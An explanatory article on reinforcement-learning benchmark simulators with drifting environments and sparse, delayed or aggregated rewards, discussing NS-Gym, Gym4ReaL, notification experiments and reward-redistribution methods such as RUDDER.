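# Benchmark simulators for reinforcement learning in changing environments with sparse feedback

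## What these benchmarks test

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers compare agents in benchmark environments, or simulators, which take an agent's actions and return observations and rewards, so that every agent faces the same task. Most simulators keep their rules fixed and give feedback after every action. In a smaller group, the environment changes gradually or abruptly while the agent is acting, or feedback comes rarely, late or only as a total. AdCraft, a simulator of search advertising, has both features.

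### The basic loop

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example that uses most of the vocabulary. A robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the agent, here the program that makes the robot's high-level decisions, receives an observation of the battery level, which is either high or low. It then chooses an action, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, only when the battery is low, return to base and recharge. The environment returns a reward and a new battery level. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running the battery flat gives a reward of −3 because a person has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Searching leaves a high battery high with probability α and low otherwise, and leaves a low battery low with probability β and flat otherwise.

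A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of a task from a starting state to an end, after which the simulator resets, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The robot's job has no natural end, so its return needs a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the return the agent can expect from there on.

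States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The chapter's notation for these probabilities is p(s′, r | s, a). Because the formula doesn't include time, the probabilities stay the same throughout the task, even if the outcome of each step is random.

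The chapter doesn't give numerical values for the robot's parameters. If a search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1, with α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, then searching on a low battery is worth 16.2 and recharging 15.8, so the best policy is to search. If the battery wears until β is 0.7, recharging is worth 15.3 and searching 14.7, so the best policy is to recharge. The crossover is at a β of about 0.86. The robot's display doesn't show this change, because the gauge still reads "low".

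### Old data and the algorithms that rely on it

An agent starts without α or β and learns from transitions. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Algorithms differ in how long they keep transitions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the common methods into on-policy methods, which learn only from actions that the current policy chose, and off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that any policy chose.

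Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy. It collects data with the current policy, shifts the policy towards the actions that did better than expected, then discards the data and collects more. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the usual practice as making only a few passes over each batch. A clipping rule or a similar control limits how far the policy moves in one update. PPO therefore needs the task to stay the same for about as long as it takes to collect and use a batch.

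The deep Q-network (DQN) is off-policy. It learns a value for every action in every state and usually picks the action with the highest value, but occasionally picks one at random to explore. It stores its transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. According to Murphy, the buffer is useful because each transition can be reused many times and random sampling breaks up the correlation between neighbouring steps. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) also uses a replay buffer and extends the approach to continuous actions, such as a motor voltage. One network proposes the action, two others estimate its value, and the training target uses the lower of the two estimates.

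Replay is sound in a fixed environment because the outcome of an action does not depend on which policy chose it. A low-battery search made by an earlier, worse policy is still a fair sample of β. Once β changes, the old searches are no longer fair samples. If a buffer is full of low-battery searches from when β was 0.9 and β then drops to 0.7, learning from uniform samples amounts to solving the task for the average β across the stored searches. The learned policy keeps searching on a low battery until about 18% of those searches date from after the drop.

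Tree search is a planning method that uses a model of the environment to play out many possible sequences of actions at each decision, then takes the first step of the best one. If the model contains β = 0.9, the planner will choose to search however many rescues follow, until something updates the model. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Bektas and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that gives planners this kind of frozen copy of the environment.

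Shortening the agent's memory reduces its reliance on stale data but makes its estimates noisier. If the agent looks only at its last ten low-battery searches, a worn battery with β = 0.7 will still go flat at most once about 15% of the time, and a good battery goes flat once on average. *Policy as Data* has the same trade-off for data from older policies, where a shorter window reduces the mismatch but increases the noise. Choosing old records more carefully helps somewhat. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) introduces a method that ranks stored transitions by a measure of how environmental change affects them. On four simulated robot-control tasks with changing conditions, it beat the best existing replay methods by 11.54%, and by 22.53% under the most extreme shift. These figures measure only the gain from better selection, which is smaller than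 the total loss caused by stale data.

Old data can become useful again when earlier conditions return. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a taxi-driving agent that faces different patterns of traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunch and in the evening. If the agent fits its policy only to the current pattern, it loses its skill at the others and has to relearn them the next day. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is a central problem in continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that never stop learning.

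### Five conditions that are easy to confuse

Papers on "realistic" reinforcement learning often treat several difficulties as one, though a simulator can switch each on separately. The can-collecting robot can face any of them without the others. The last condition in the table, delayed or aggregated feedback, has two rows.

| Condition | The robot under it | Does a longer record help? |
|---|---|---|
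| Stochastic | A search on a low battery sometimes ends flat, at fixed odds | Yes, the averages settle |
| Non-stationary | The battery wears, so the odds themselves move | Only the part since the change, unless old conditions return |
| Partially observed | The robot cannot see which rooms hold cans | Yes, if the agent can use its memory |
| Sparsely rewarded | The whole building yields one can a day | Yes, but nearly every entry is a zero |
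| Delayed | Credit for a can arrives 20 steps after the pickup | Yes, once the agent matches credit to action |
| Aggregated | The office reports one total each evening | Slowly, by comparing days with different actions |

The NRoom task in *DARLING* (2026) shows the difference between stochastic and non-stationary environments. The agent walks through a chain of five small rooms, and each move goes to the intended square with probability 0.95 and to another neighbouring square otherwise. These moves are stochastic, but their probabilities stay fixed. The task is non-stationary because the reward in the final room changes during the run, so the agent has to keep checking whether the long walk is still better than an easier reward near the start of the chain. A change made in small steps is called drift, and an abrupt switch from one set of rules to another is called a change point.

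Partial observability means that the agent's current observation does not reveal the full state. In the grid world of *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the agent collects mushrooms and sees only a square window centred on itself. Widening the window to the size of the world makes the task fully observed without changing the mushrooms. According to *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), researchers test most algorithms for this condition only with masked features and added noise, not with blocked views or opponents whose intentions are unknown.

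A designer can make rewards sparse or frequent without changing the physics of a task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two ways to reward an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. In the first, the reward is +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. In the second, it is 0 until the pole falls, and then −1. Under the second scheme, feedback becomes rarer as the agent improves, because the pole falls less often.

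*A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) introduces a suite from Google and DeepMind with a setting that delays actions, observations or rewards by a chosen number of steps, such as 20. Every reward still arrives, so the feedback is not sparse, but an agent that credits its latest action for the latest reward will misjudge which actions earn rewards. This delay differs from the ordinary long-run consequences of actions in any MDP, where a robot that recharges now and finds cans later still receives each reward on time. AdCraft reports aggregated feedback, which loses more information than delayed feedback because a single total doesn't show which actions contributed to it.

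### Why hidden drift looks like partial observability

The person who builds the simulator can distinguish all five conditions, but the agent may be unable to tell two of them apart. For example, a worn battery and a new one both show "low", but the best action differs. Murphy describes the same problem in navigation, where an agent's view of a door could match many places in a building, and each place may call for a different move.

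A proposition in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows that any MDP whose transitions or rewards change with time can be rewritten as an unchanging, partially observed one. The new state consists of the old state plus the time t, so the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a, t) are fixed. The task is partially observed because the agent still sees only the old state, which leaves t hidden. For the robot, the hidden variable is the age of the battery. Tang and colleagues accordingly treat unannounced changes in reward and a narrow field of view as two ways to hide information from an agent.

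This equivalence suggests giving the agent memory. For example, an agent that needed three rescues in its last ten searches has evidence about its battery that the gauge does not provide. The agent can keep its last few observations, or it can use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) has the agent estimate the hidden parameters themselves. If the agent knew their true values, the state and the parameters together would form a fully observed MDP, and standard algorithms would apply.

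The equivalence has limits because time never takes the same value twice, so experience at one moment carries over to the next only if the change follows some pattern. According to the 2020 review, arbitrary change gives no consistent signal and makes learning impossible. Researchers therefore assume some structure, such as a cap on how fast the rules change or long periods of constancy between switches. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the hidden parameter drifts gradually and may return to earlier values, which makes old skills worth keeping. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) notes that a partially observed model can account for slow change in theory, but that a general-purpose hidden state without built-in structure may slow the learning of adaptive policies.

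A simulator can also change the environment without hiding the change. If the robot's display showed β, the battery would still wear out, but the drift would no longer be hidden. Some simulators send a notification when the environment changes so that researchers can separate the performance an agent loses in detecting a change from the performance it loses in responding to it.

### Why experiments start in simulation

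In real applications, these conditions tend to occur together. An advertiser cannot see rivals' bids, few people who see an advertisement click on it, demand changes with the season, and a sale may follow days after the click. In medicine, a treatment's result may take months to show, and part of the patient's condition cannot be observed. In the power-grid task of *Gym4ReaL*, a suite of practical simulators (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), an agent manages a battery that wears down with use. The agent has only estimates of supply and demand, and it does not control market prices. Robots have noisy sensors, slow responses and worn parts. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold remark that real systems rarely pose just one such challenge, and their suite lets users combine several at rising levels of difficulty. Realistic simulators do not always combine these conditions, however. Of the six application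 areas in *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni and colleagues mark only currency trading as non-stationary, and it is also the only one they mark as partially observed.

Experiments on real systems are slow and expensive, and an exploring agent can do damage. Simulation avoids these problems. In changing environments, it also lets the experimenter work out what the best policy would have earned at every moment, which nobody can do for a live advertising market, because the experimenter sets the hidden parameters. For example, the experimenter needs to know that β is 0.7 to calculate that a robot starting on a high battery has an expected return of 15.1 if it keeps searching whenever the battery runs low, and 16.9 if it recharges instead.

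Being able to repeat an experiment matters almost as much. Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning vary so much from run to run that valid conclusions are hard to draw, and a real market's changes can't be repeated for a second agent. A simulator can replay the same sequence of changes for every agent, then again with one condition switched off. *Forager* is fast enough to make this practical, running at up to a hundred thousand frames a second, and a version for graphics processors runs hundreds of independent trials in parallel.

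Salaorni and colleagues point out that standard simulators supply endless samples and let agents explore without harm, so an agent that masters them may not do well where data are limited and mistakes cost money. A simulator of a changing environment is still somewhat artificial, because its changes follow a rule that a programmer wrote.

To turn the can-collecting robot into a benchmark of this kind, a designer has to choose how the environment changes, what the agent sees, and how to score it. For example, β might fall by 0.001 a day from 0.9, or drop to 0.7 overnight. The agent could see the battery level and the cans collected after every action, or only a single total each evening, and it might or might not be notified that the battery has worn. Under the slow decline, the best policy for each day's battery switches from searching to recharging on day 37, so the score has to measure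 how much an agent loses by switching on day 60 or never switching.

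## How a simulator changes the environment

The robot's battery was represented by one number, β, and the designer had to choose between two rules for lowering it. Simulators of changing environments extend this to a set of parameters that govern the task, written θ (theta), and the designer adds a rule that changes them while the agent acts. In a pole-balancing task, θ might include gravity and the mass of the pole. In a frozen-lake task, it might include the probability that a step goes in the intended direction.

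The transition probabilities then become p(s′ | s, a, θ), and a separate rule moves the parameters from one step to the next:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t)

While θ is constant, the task is an ordinary MDP. For the robot's battery, f describes either the slow decline or the overnight drop. The rule f can also include randomness, so that θ drifts unpredictably. Because f does not depend on the agent's action a, the agent's behavior does not affect how the environment changes.

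Keplinger and colleagues took this structure for their toolkit NS-Gym from a 1991 engineering model of systems that switch settings at random moments. The sojourn time is how long the system stays in one setting before it switches. If sojourn times are memoryless, a long wait does not make a change more likely. If they are not, as with a machine part that is more likely to fail as it ages, an agent that counts the steps since the last change can partly anticipate the next one.

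### Classifying changes

| Question | Common answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Transitions, rewards or both | Stronger gravity makes a pole fall faster; a new price list changes what a sale earns |
| When? | Once, periodically, at random moments or at every step | Gravity changes at step 50, or every third step |
| How? | By a fixed increment, a random walk, a step of limited size or a jump | Pole mass rises by 0.1, or jumps from 0.1 to 1.5 |
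| Do old conditions return? | Never, by chance or on a cycle | A worn battery stays worn; rush hour comes back every morning |

The term "non-stationary" covers tasks with little in common, because the answers to these questions can be combined in any way. Keplinger and colleagues sort eleven earlier formulations by similar questions. The rewards alone change in three of them, the transitions alone in four, and both in the other four. The agent finds out that something has changed in six of the formulations, but it also learns the new values in only two of those.

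In a contextual MDP, the parameters change only between episodes, so each episode has its own fixed setting, or context. The agent never faces a change during an episode, but it needs a policy that works across many contexts. NS-Gym can also produce such tasks. In one small experiment with it, training on nine contexts spaced evenly over the range, instead of nine random ones, raised the average CartPole score from 0.67 to 0.82 but lowered the MountainCar score from 0.34 to 0.19.

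There are two common ways to limit how much θ changes. A Lipschitz bound caps each step, so that θ never moves by more than L at a time. A variation budget caps the total movement over the run. With L = 0.01, θ can move by at most 1 in 100 steps, and only gradually. A variation budget of 1 allows the same total movement, but θ can make it all in one jump.

A simulator can change the environment at regular intervals without repeating earlier conditions. For example, if gravity rises by 1 every third step, it never returns to an earlier value. A random walk has no fixed direction, so θ may return to an earlier value, but at an unpredictable time.

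### How NS-Gym builds a change

NS-Gym builds on existing tasks from *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that gives reinforcement-learning environments a standard interface. An agent calls one function to reset the task and another to take a step, which returns the next observation and reward. NS-Gym adds a wrapper, a layer of code that changes the task's parameters but keeps the same interface.

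For each parameter, the user supplies a scheduler, which returns true or false at each time step to control when the parameter changes, and an update function, which computes the new value. Because the two are separate, the same random walk can run at every step, every third step or at random moments without new code.

The parameters the user can change depend on the task. In CartPole, they are gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the length of the pole, the pushing force and the length of a time step. In the grid worlds, the parameter is the probability of moving in the intended direction. For simulated robots, the user can change the mass of individual limbs, the friction of the floor or the damping of a joint. The ready-made parameters all affect transitions, so a task like NRoom, where the reward moves, needs custom code.

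A changing environment also runs more slowly. FrozenLake stores its transition probabilities in a table, which the program has to rebuild after every change. A step that includes an update takes 299 microseconds, compared with 11 in the original environment. CartPole computes its physics from a formula, so its step time only doubles, from 14 to 28 microseconds.

The user also chooses how much the agent finds out. Keplinger and colleagues model this on deployed systems, where one component may monitor the environment for anomalies and another may update the agent's model. NS-Gym has three kinds of notification:

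- Basic notification adds a flag to the observation for each parameter, showing whether it has changed.
- Detailed notification adds the size of the change. For a probability distribution, this is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- Agents that plan can also get a copy of the environment to simulate in. With detailed notification, the copy has the current parameter values. Without it, the copy has the original values.

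Even the up-to-date copy contains the current value of θ and no information about f, so a planner that simulates 50 steps ahead will use the current gravity for all 50.

### A pole that gets heavier

CartPole is a version of the pole-balancing task described earlier, in which the agent pushes the cart left or right. The documentation for version 1.1.0 of the package (November 2026), by Keplinger and colleagues, has a worked example in which the pole's mass rises by 0.1 at every step and gravity takes a random walk every third step. The program works as follows:

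1. It creates the standard CartPole task from Gymnasium.
2. It creates two schedulers, one that returns true at every step and one that returns true at every third step.
3. It attaches an update function to each, adding 0.1 for the first and taking a random step for the second.
4. It assigns the pole's mass to the first update function and gravity to the second.
5. It wraps the task and switches on basic notification.
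6. It runs a planner that picks an action, takes a step and fetches a new planning copy, until the pole falls or time runs out.

After the first action, the observation holds the usual four numbers for the cart and pole, a change flag of 1 for both mass and gravity, a change size of 0.0 for both, and a clock reading of 1. The change sizes are 0.0 by default because detailed notification is off. The pole's mass has already doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2.

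Fetching a new copy each time does not help the planner. With basic notification, every copy has the original parameters, so after 100 steps the planner still simulates a pole with a mass of 0.1, while the real pole's mass has reached 10.1.

Knowing the time could in principle fill this gap. The pole's mass after t steps is 0.1 + 0.1t, so an agent that had practised with the drifting pole could work out the mass from the time. This is an example of the equivalence from the previous section, with time as the missing part of the state. The agent couldn't work out gravity the same way, because it would know how many random steps gravity had taken but not their sum. If each random step has a standard deviation of σ, gravity has typically moved by about 10σ after 300 time steps.

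### The experiments

Keplinger and colleagues use four tasks in their NS-Gym experiments. Agents train and plan in a fixed version of each task and face the changing version only when the test begins. The task changes either once or continuously.

| Task | Reward | Single change | Continuous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +1 per step upright, for up to 2,500 steps | Pole mass from 0.1 to 1.0 or 1.5 | Pole mass up by 0.1 every step |
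| FrozenLake | +1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | Chance of moving as intended from 0.7 to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 | Chance down from 1.0 to 0.4 over three steps |
| CliffWalking | −1 per step, −100 per fall, +100 for the goal | Chance from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 | Chance down from 1.0 to 0.8 over ten steps |
| Bridge | +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into a hole | Chance from 0.7 to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 | Chance down by 0.1 per step to a threshold |

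Despite their different labels, the single and continuous changes are often similar in practice. Each single change happens right after the first step, so the agent spends almost the whole episode in the new conditions. The continuous change ends after three steps on FrozenLake, where episodes can last 100 steps, and after ten on CliffWalking, where they can last 200. Only CartPole keeps changing until the episode ends, and by step 14 its pole is already as heavy as in the harsher single-change test.

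Five of the six agents plan with tree search. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates the value of an action by playing out random sequences of moves in its model. AlphaZero guides the search with a neural network, trained here on the fixed task. Policy-augmented MCTS (PA-MCTS) mixes the search's estimates with values from an old policy, and a weight α between 0 and 1 sets the old policy's share. Risk-averse tree search (RATS) looks three steps ahead and plans for the worst change. Adaptive MCTS (ADA-MCTS) acts cautiously while it learns the new dynamics. The sixth agent, double deep Q-learning (DDQN), is a variant of DQN and does not plan.

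"With notification" therefore means different things for different agents. The planners get a model with the current parameters, while DDQN gets 0.4 seconds to collect data from the current model and train on it. The published comparison covers only these conditions and no notification, so it doesn't show how much it would help to tell an agent only that a change had occurred. Keplinger and colleagues ran ADA-MCTS only without notification because it is designed to learn about the change by itself.

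The next table gives the mean scores under continuous change, first without notification and then with it. RATS does not apply to CartPole.

| Agent | CartPole | Bridge | FrozenLake | CliffWalking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 149 → 703 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.15 | −908 → −847 |
| PA-MCTS, α = 0.25 | 109 → 1,392 | −0.02 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.20 | −732 → −804 |
| PA-MCTS, α = 0.75 | 96 → 100 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.04 | −132 → −75 |
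| AlphaZero | 251 → 204 | 1.00 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 76 → 78 |
| DDQN | 96 → 101 | −0.84 → −0.44 | 0.27 → 0.10 | −360 → −138 |
| RATS | – | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.71 → 0.71 | −708 → −933 |

The gains on CartPole are very large. With a current model, MCTS kept the pole up for 703 steps on average, by which time the pole's mass had risen to about 70. PA-MCTS did even better when α was 0.25. At 0.75, it scored about the same as DDQN whether or not it had the new model, because it gave most of the weight to values from the old environment.

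### Does notification help?

Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notification generally improves most methods, and that MCTS and PA-MCTS gain consistently across environments. Their scores support this on CartPole but hardly anywhere else. Under continuous change, notification raised the score in 14 of 27 comparisons, lowered it in 10 and left it the same in three, counting each setting of α separately. Only nine of these differences exceed twice their combined standard error, and the rest are small enough to be noise. Five of the nine are gains and four are losses. Three of the gains are on CartPole, and the other two are for DDQN, the agent that doesn't plan.

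The single-change results don't support the general claim any better. Notification raised about 35 of 75 scores and lowered about as many. On CliffWalking it lowered 16 of 21. The largest of these drops, from −477.50 to −1,286 for PA-MCTS with α = 0.5, is doubtful because −477.50 also appears in the table for a different α and level of slipperiness, which looks like a copying error. The error margins are also uneven. On one version of Bridge, where scores can only lie between −1 and 1, AlphaZero's margin is ±0.1 with notification and ±0.56 without.

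Even so, some of the losses are too large to attribute to noise. AlphaZero's fall on Bridge from 1.00 to 0.60 is five times its standard error. One plausible but untested reason is that the planner's copy of the environment is frozen. Bridge has a near goal and a safer one farther away, and the ground gets more slippery with every step. A planner with the original model, in which nobody slips, would take the shortest route and get across early. A planner with a current snapshot accounts for the present risk and may take a longer route, without allowing for the ground getting worse on the way.

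In other cases, an accurate model doesn't improve the agent's score. When FrozenLake's chance of moving as intended changes to 0.8, MCTS scores 0.53 with either model and RATS scores 0.97 with either. Random playouts rarely reach a distant goal, so MCTS learns little from them even when the model's transition probabilities are correct.

Caution can also keep RATS from reaching the goal. On the version of Bridge where the chance changes to 0.8, it scored −0.01 without notification, with a standard error of 0.01. The task gives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole, so this score means that in nearly every episode the agent avoided the holes but did not cross. When the chance fell to 0.4, RATS scored −0.98 without notification and 0.34 with it, one of the largest gains in the set.

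The size of a change is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. For its grid worlds, NS-Gym can report the largest difference in any transition probability between the old and new versions. On FrozenLake, this measure is 0.1 whether the probability of moving in the intended direction falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which makes the lake more slippery, or rises from 0.7 to 0.8. DDQN, when not notified of the change, scored 0.66 after the fall and 0.91 after the rise.

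Keplinger and colleagues ran three further tasks with agents that learn a policy directly, without a model of the environment: PPO, A2C (a simpler on-policy method) and DDPG (the method that TD3 extends). All three agents trained on the original task and were not told when it changed. In a task of holding up a pendulum, where a perfect score is zero, PPO scored −153 at the training mass of 1, −236 at mass 1.5 and −321 at mass 2. DDPG scored about the same as PPO at mass 1 and better at 1.5 (−197), but fell to −677 at mass 2. An agent can therefore cope well with a moderate change and fail abruptly at a larger one.

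A designer can also easily write a drift that makes the task impossible, and then every agent fails, however well it adapts. In MountainCar, a car has to rock its way out of a valley. DDPG scored 94 in the original task and −91 under a drift that cut the engine's power by 10% at every step. After 22 steps the engine has less than a tenth of its original power, and probably no policy could still get the car out.

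### Change from recorded data

A simulator can also read its changes from a file. At each step, it takes the next entry from a record of past prices, rainfall or electricity demand instead of computing θ from a formula. These changes really happened, and they can include patterns that a programmer might not think to write.

The Gym4ReaL suite of Salaorni and colleagues has several tasks of this kind, including currency trading, the one they mark as non-stationary. In that task, the agent trades euros against dollars from 8:00 to 18:00 New York time. Every five minutes it chooses to bet €100,000 on a rise or a fall, or to hold nothing. It sees the last 60 one-minute price changes, the time of day and its own position. Its reward is the profit or loss from the price change, minus a small fee whenever it switches position. The prices are historical, with 2019 and 2020 used for training, 2021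 for model selection and 2022 for testing.

Neither PPO nor DQN consistently beat two passive strategies, which bet on a rise all day or on a fall all day, though both reduced the day-to-day swings in profit. The task therefore gives only weak evidence that standard agents can cope with a changing market. The learned policies are also unstable. Salaorni and colleagues show three policies that PPO learned from the same data with different random seeds, and they differ markedly in when they buy and sell.

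Standard agents did better on the tasks that the suite treats as stationary. One task is to control water releases from Lake Como in northern Italy, using daily records from 1946 to 2010. PPO was trained on the first 52 years and tested on the last 13. It earned a higher return than four simple rules: release a random amount, a constant average amount, the maximum, or a moving average of past demand. Its results varied little from year to year, and it avoided overflows much better than the rules did.

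In the microgrid task, the agent manages a home battery alongside solar panels and a connection to the main grid. PPO was trained on data from 2015 to 2019 and tested on 28 new households in 2020. The baselines were random actions, never using the battery, using it as much as possible, and splitting the power equally between battery and grid. PPO made a higher average profit than all of them, but its results varied widely, which Salaorni and colleagues take as a sign that the task needs better algorithms. Some of this variation may come from differences in how much electricity the households use and when. The published settings list a single random seed for this task, so the results don't measure how much PPO's performance varies between training runs.

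The microgrid task is called stationary even though its prices and demand change all the time, because much of the change is cyclical and the observation includes the time of day and the time of year. An agent can learn that demand rises in the evening in the same way it learns anything else about the state.

The microgrid's battery loses capacity with age and use, but the agent observes only its charge and temperature, not its remaining capacity. The same charge reading therefore corresponds to less stored energy as the years pass, as it does for the can-collecting robot with its worn battery. Under the definitions used here, the microgrid is a partially observed task with hidden drift, though Salaorni and colleagues mark it as neither.

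### What formulas and records leave out

An experimenter can switch off drift generated by a formula and rerun the task, but cannot do this when the drift comes from recorded data. The trading task has no version in which the market stays the same, so when PPO fails to beat a passive strategy, nobody can tell whether it failed because the market changed or because prices were too noisy to predict. Salaorni and colleagues name both difficulties.

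A historical record also contains only one sequence of events. At one decision every five minutes, a trading day has about 120 decisions and two years have roughly 60,000. PPO and DQN trained for about 7 million steps. If each step is one decision, they replayed the two years more than a hundred times, with many chances to memorise accidents of 2019 and 2020. Salaorni and colleagues warn that it is very easy to overfit when choosing an algorithm's settings by hand. Testing on a later year catches some of this overfitting, but only until researchers start tuning their methods to that year. A random walk, by contrast, can produce a new history for every run.

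Changes made by formula lack realism. Most of NS-Gym's published scores come from tasks with a pole, a pendulum or a few small grids, and each test changes a single number. Keplinger and colleagues acknowledge that the base environments lack diversity. The toolkit also supports simulated robots with dozens of adjustable parameters, but the published experiments don't include them. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold's suite can also perturb the physics of simulated robots, and AdCraft applies random walks to the parameters of an advertising market.

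With either approach, the agent usually doesn't cause the change. In NS-Gym the pole gets heavier at the same rate however hard the agent pushes. The recorded exchange rate doesn't react when the agent buys. Salaorni and colleagues note that their trading task ignores market impact, which they consider a minor omission for a currency pair as heavily traded as the euro and the dollar. They are probably right for a €100,000 position, but the omission would matter more in a small market, where one buyer's bids can move the price. The microgrid's battery is again the exception, because the agent wears it out by using it. The reward includes the cost of that wear, so the agent has to weigh today's profit against the battery's remaining capacity next year.

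## How a simulator makes feedback sparse, late or aggregated

A simulator can make a task much harder to learn without changing its rules, by changing what the agent finds out about its results. Suppose the can-collecting robot works an eight-step shift. It searches twice on a high battery and finds 2 cans, then 1. The battery drops to low, so the robot waits, and someone brings it 1 can. It then searches on the low battery and goes flat, for a reward of -3. It searches twice more and finds 2 cans, then none. The battery drops to low again, so the robot recharges, then searches once more and finds 3 cans. The return is 6.

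The table shows what the agent receives at each step under different designs. A dash means that it receives no feedback.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward, on time | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sparse: only rescues count | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed by two steps | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| One total per four steps | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | 5 |
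| One total per episode | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| One success-or-failure bit | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Battery gauge, working | high | high | low | low | high | high | low | high |
| Battery gauge, frozen at steps 3 and 4 | high | high | high | high | high | high | low | high |

In the sparse row, seven of the eight steps have the same reward. The task has also changed, because a robot that waits all day now scores as well as one that fills a sack with cans. A designer can keep rewards sparse and avoid this side effect by rewarding only the final goal, as FrozenLake does.

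A delay keeps every reward but delivers it later. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines a wrapper that delays the rewards of any task by k steps and delivers any remaining rewards at the last step. In the table, the −3 arrives at step 6, right after a harmless search on a high battery. The best policy stays the same in theory, but the agent has to learn which of its recent steps had nothing to do with the reward.

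Sensor faults corrupt the observations but not the rewards. A stuck sensor repeats an old value for a while, and a dropped sensor sends a default value such as zero. With the frozen gauge, the robot's battery runs out at step 4 while the gauge still reads "high". The agent then wrongly learns that searching with a high battery can end in a rescue.

A total, such as those in AdCraft's daily reports, does not show how much each step earned, and a single bit does not show even the total. In real applications, a total can also mix the effects of several past decisions. Wang, Wang and Huang (2021), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback*, give the example of a company whose advertisement keeps producing clicks for several days while the company launches others, so each day's count includes clicks from several advertisements.

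Wang and colleagues study this problem in a multi-armed bandit, a task with a set of actions and no changing state. Their algorithm repeats one action for a whole round before choosing again, without separating the counts, and the rounds get longer over time. If the effect of an advertisement lasts three days, only the first three days of a 30-day round contain clicks left over from an earlier choice, and this share shrinks as the rounds lengthen. The algorithm doesn't require knowing in advance how long the effects last, but it does require the market to stay the same during a round, which is a problem where demand drifts. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) studies the same kind of feedback in MDPs.

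### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which past actions earned a reward. Most algorithms rely on the discounted return for this. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that the discounted return gives the actions closest to a reward the strongest learning signal, whether or not they caused it. If the robot receives only its shift total of 6, and γ is 0.9, its last search gets credit of 6 and its first search gets 2.9. The search that ended in a rescue gets 3.9, more than the first search, even though the first search found 2 cans.

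Delayed rewards cause trouble for both standard ways of estimating values from returns. Temporal-difference learning, which DQN uses, updates each step's value from the reward and the estimated value of the next step, so information about a late reward moves back only one step at a time. According to *RUDDER* (2018), the number of updates this method needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimates use the whole return at once, but chance events at every step of the episode affect the credit for each action.

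### Learning per-step rewards from totals

The main remedy is to learn a reward for each step, chosen so that the learned rewards add up to the total the simulator reported. In its simplest form, the agent looks for a function r̂ that makes this squared error as small as possible, averaged over the episodes it has seen:

(R − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_T, a_T)])²

Here R is the reported total and T is the number of steps. The agent then trains on r̂ as if the simulator had supplied it.

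The robot's shift contains five searches on a high battery, one wait, one search on a low battery and one recharge. A single total of 6 is not enough to work out the four unknown values. Suppose that on another shift the robot recharges at step 4 instead of searching, everything else stays the same, and the total is 9. The difference between the totals shows that the low-battery search was worth 3 less than a recharge. In practice the number of cans varies and most low-battery searches end well, so the agent needs many shifts with different mixes of actions.

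*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes a simple version of this idea, which scores each action in each state by the average total of the episodes that contain it. On the robot's two shifts, this gives the low-battery search a score of 6 and everything else 7.5. The bad action still scores lowest, but by 1.5 instead of 3. The paper's own method fits a random subset of the steps in each episode and scales the result up. This takes less computation on long episodes than summing over every step, but makes the estimates less accurate.

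*RUDDER* uses a recurrent network to predict the final total at each step of an episode. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. If the network predicts a total of 9 before the low-battery search and 6 after it, that step gets −3. The changes add up to the final prediction, so the redistributed rewards differ from the reported total only by the network's prediction error. The network needs episodes with different outcomes to learn. In the implementation of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), training starts only after 256 episodes with more than one distinct return. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that write out their reasoning and get a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer.

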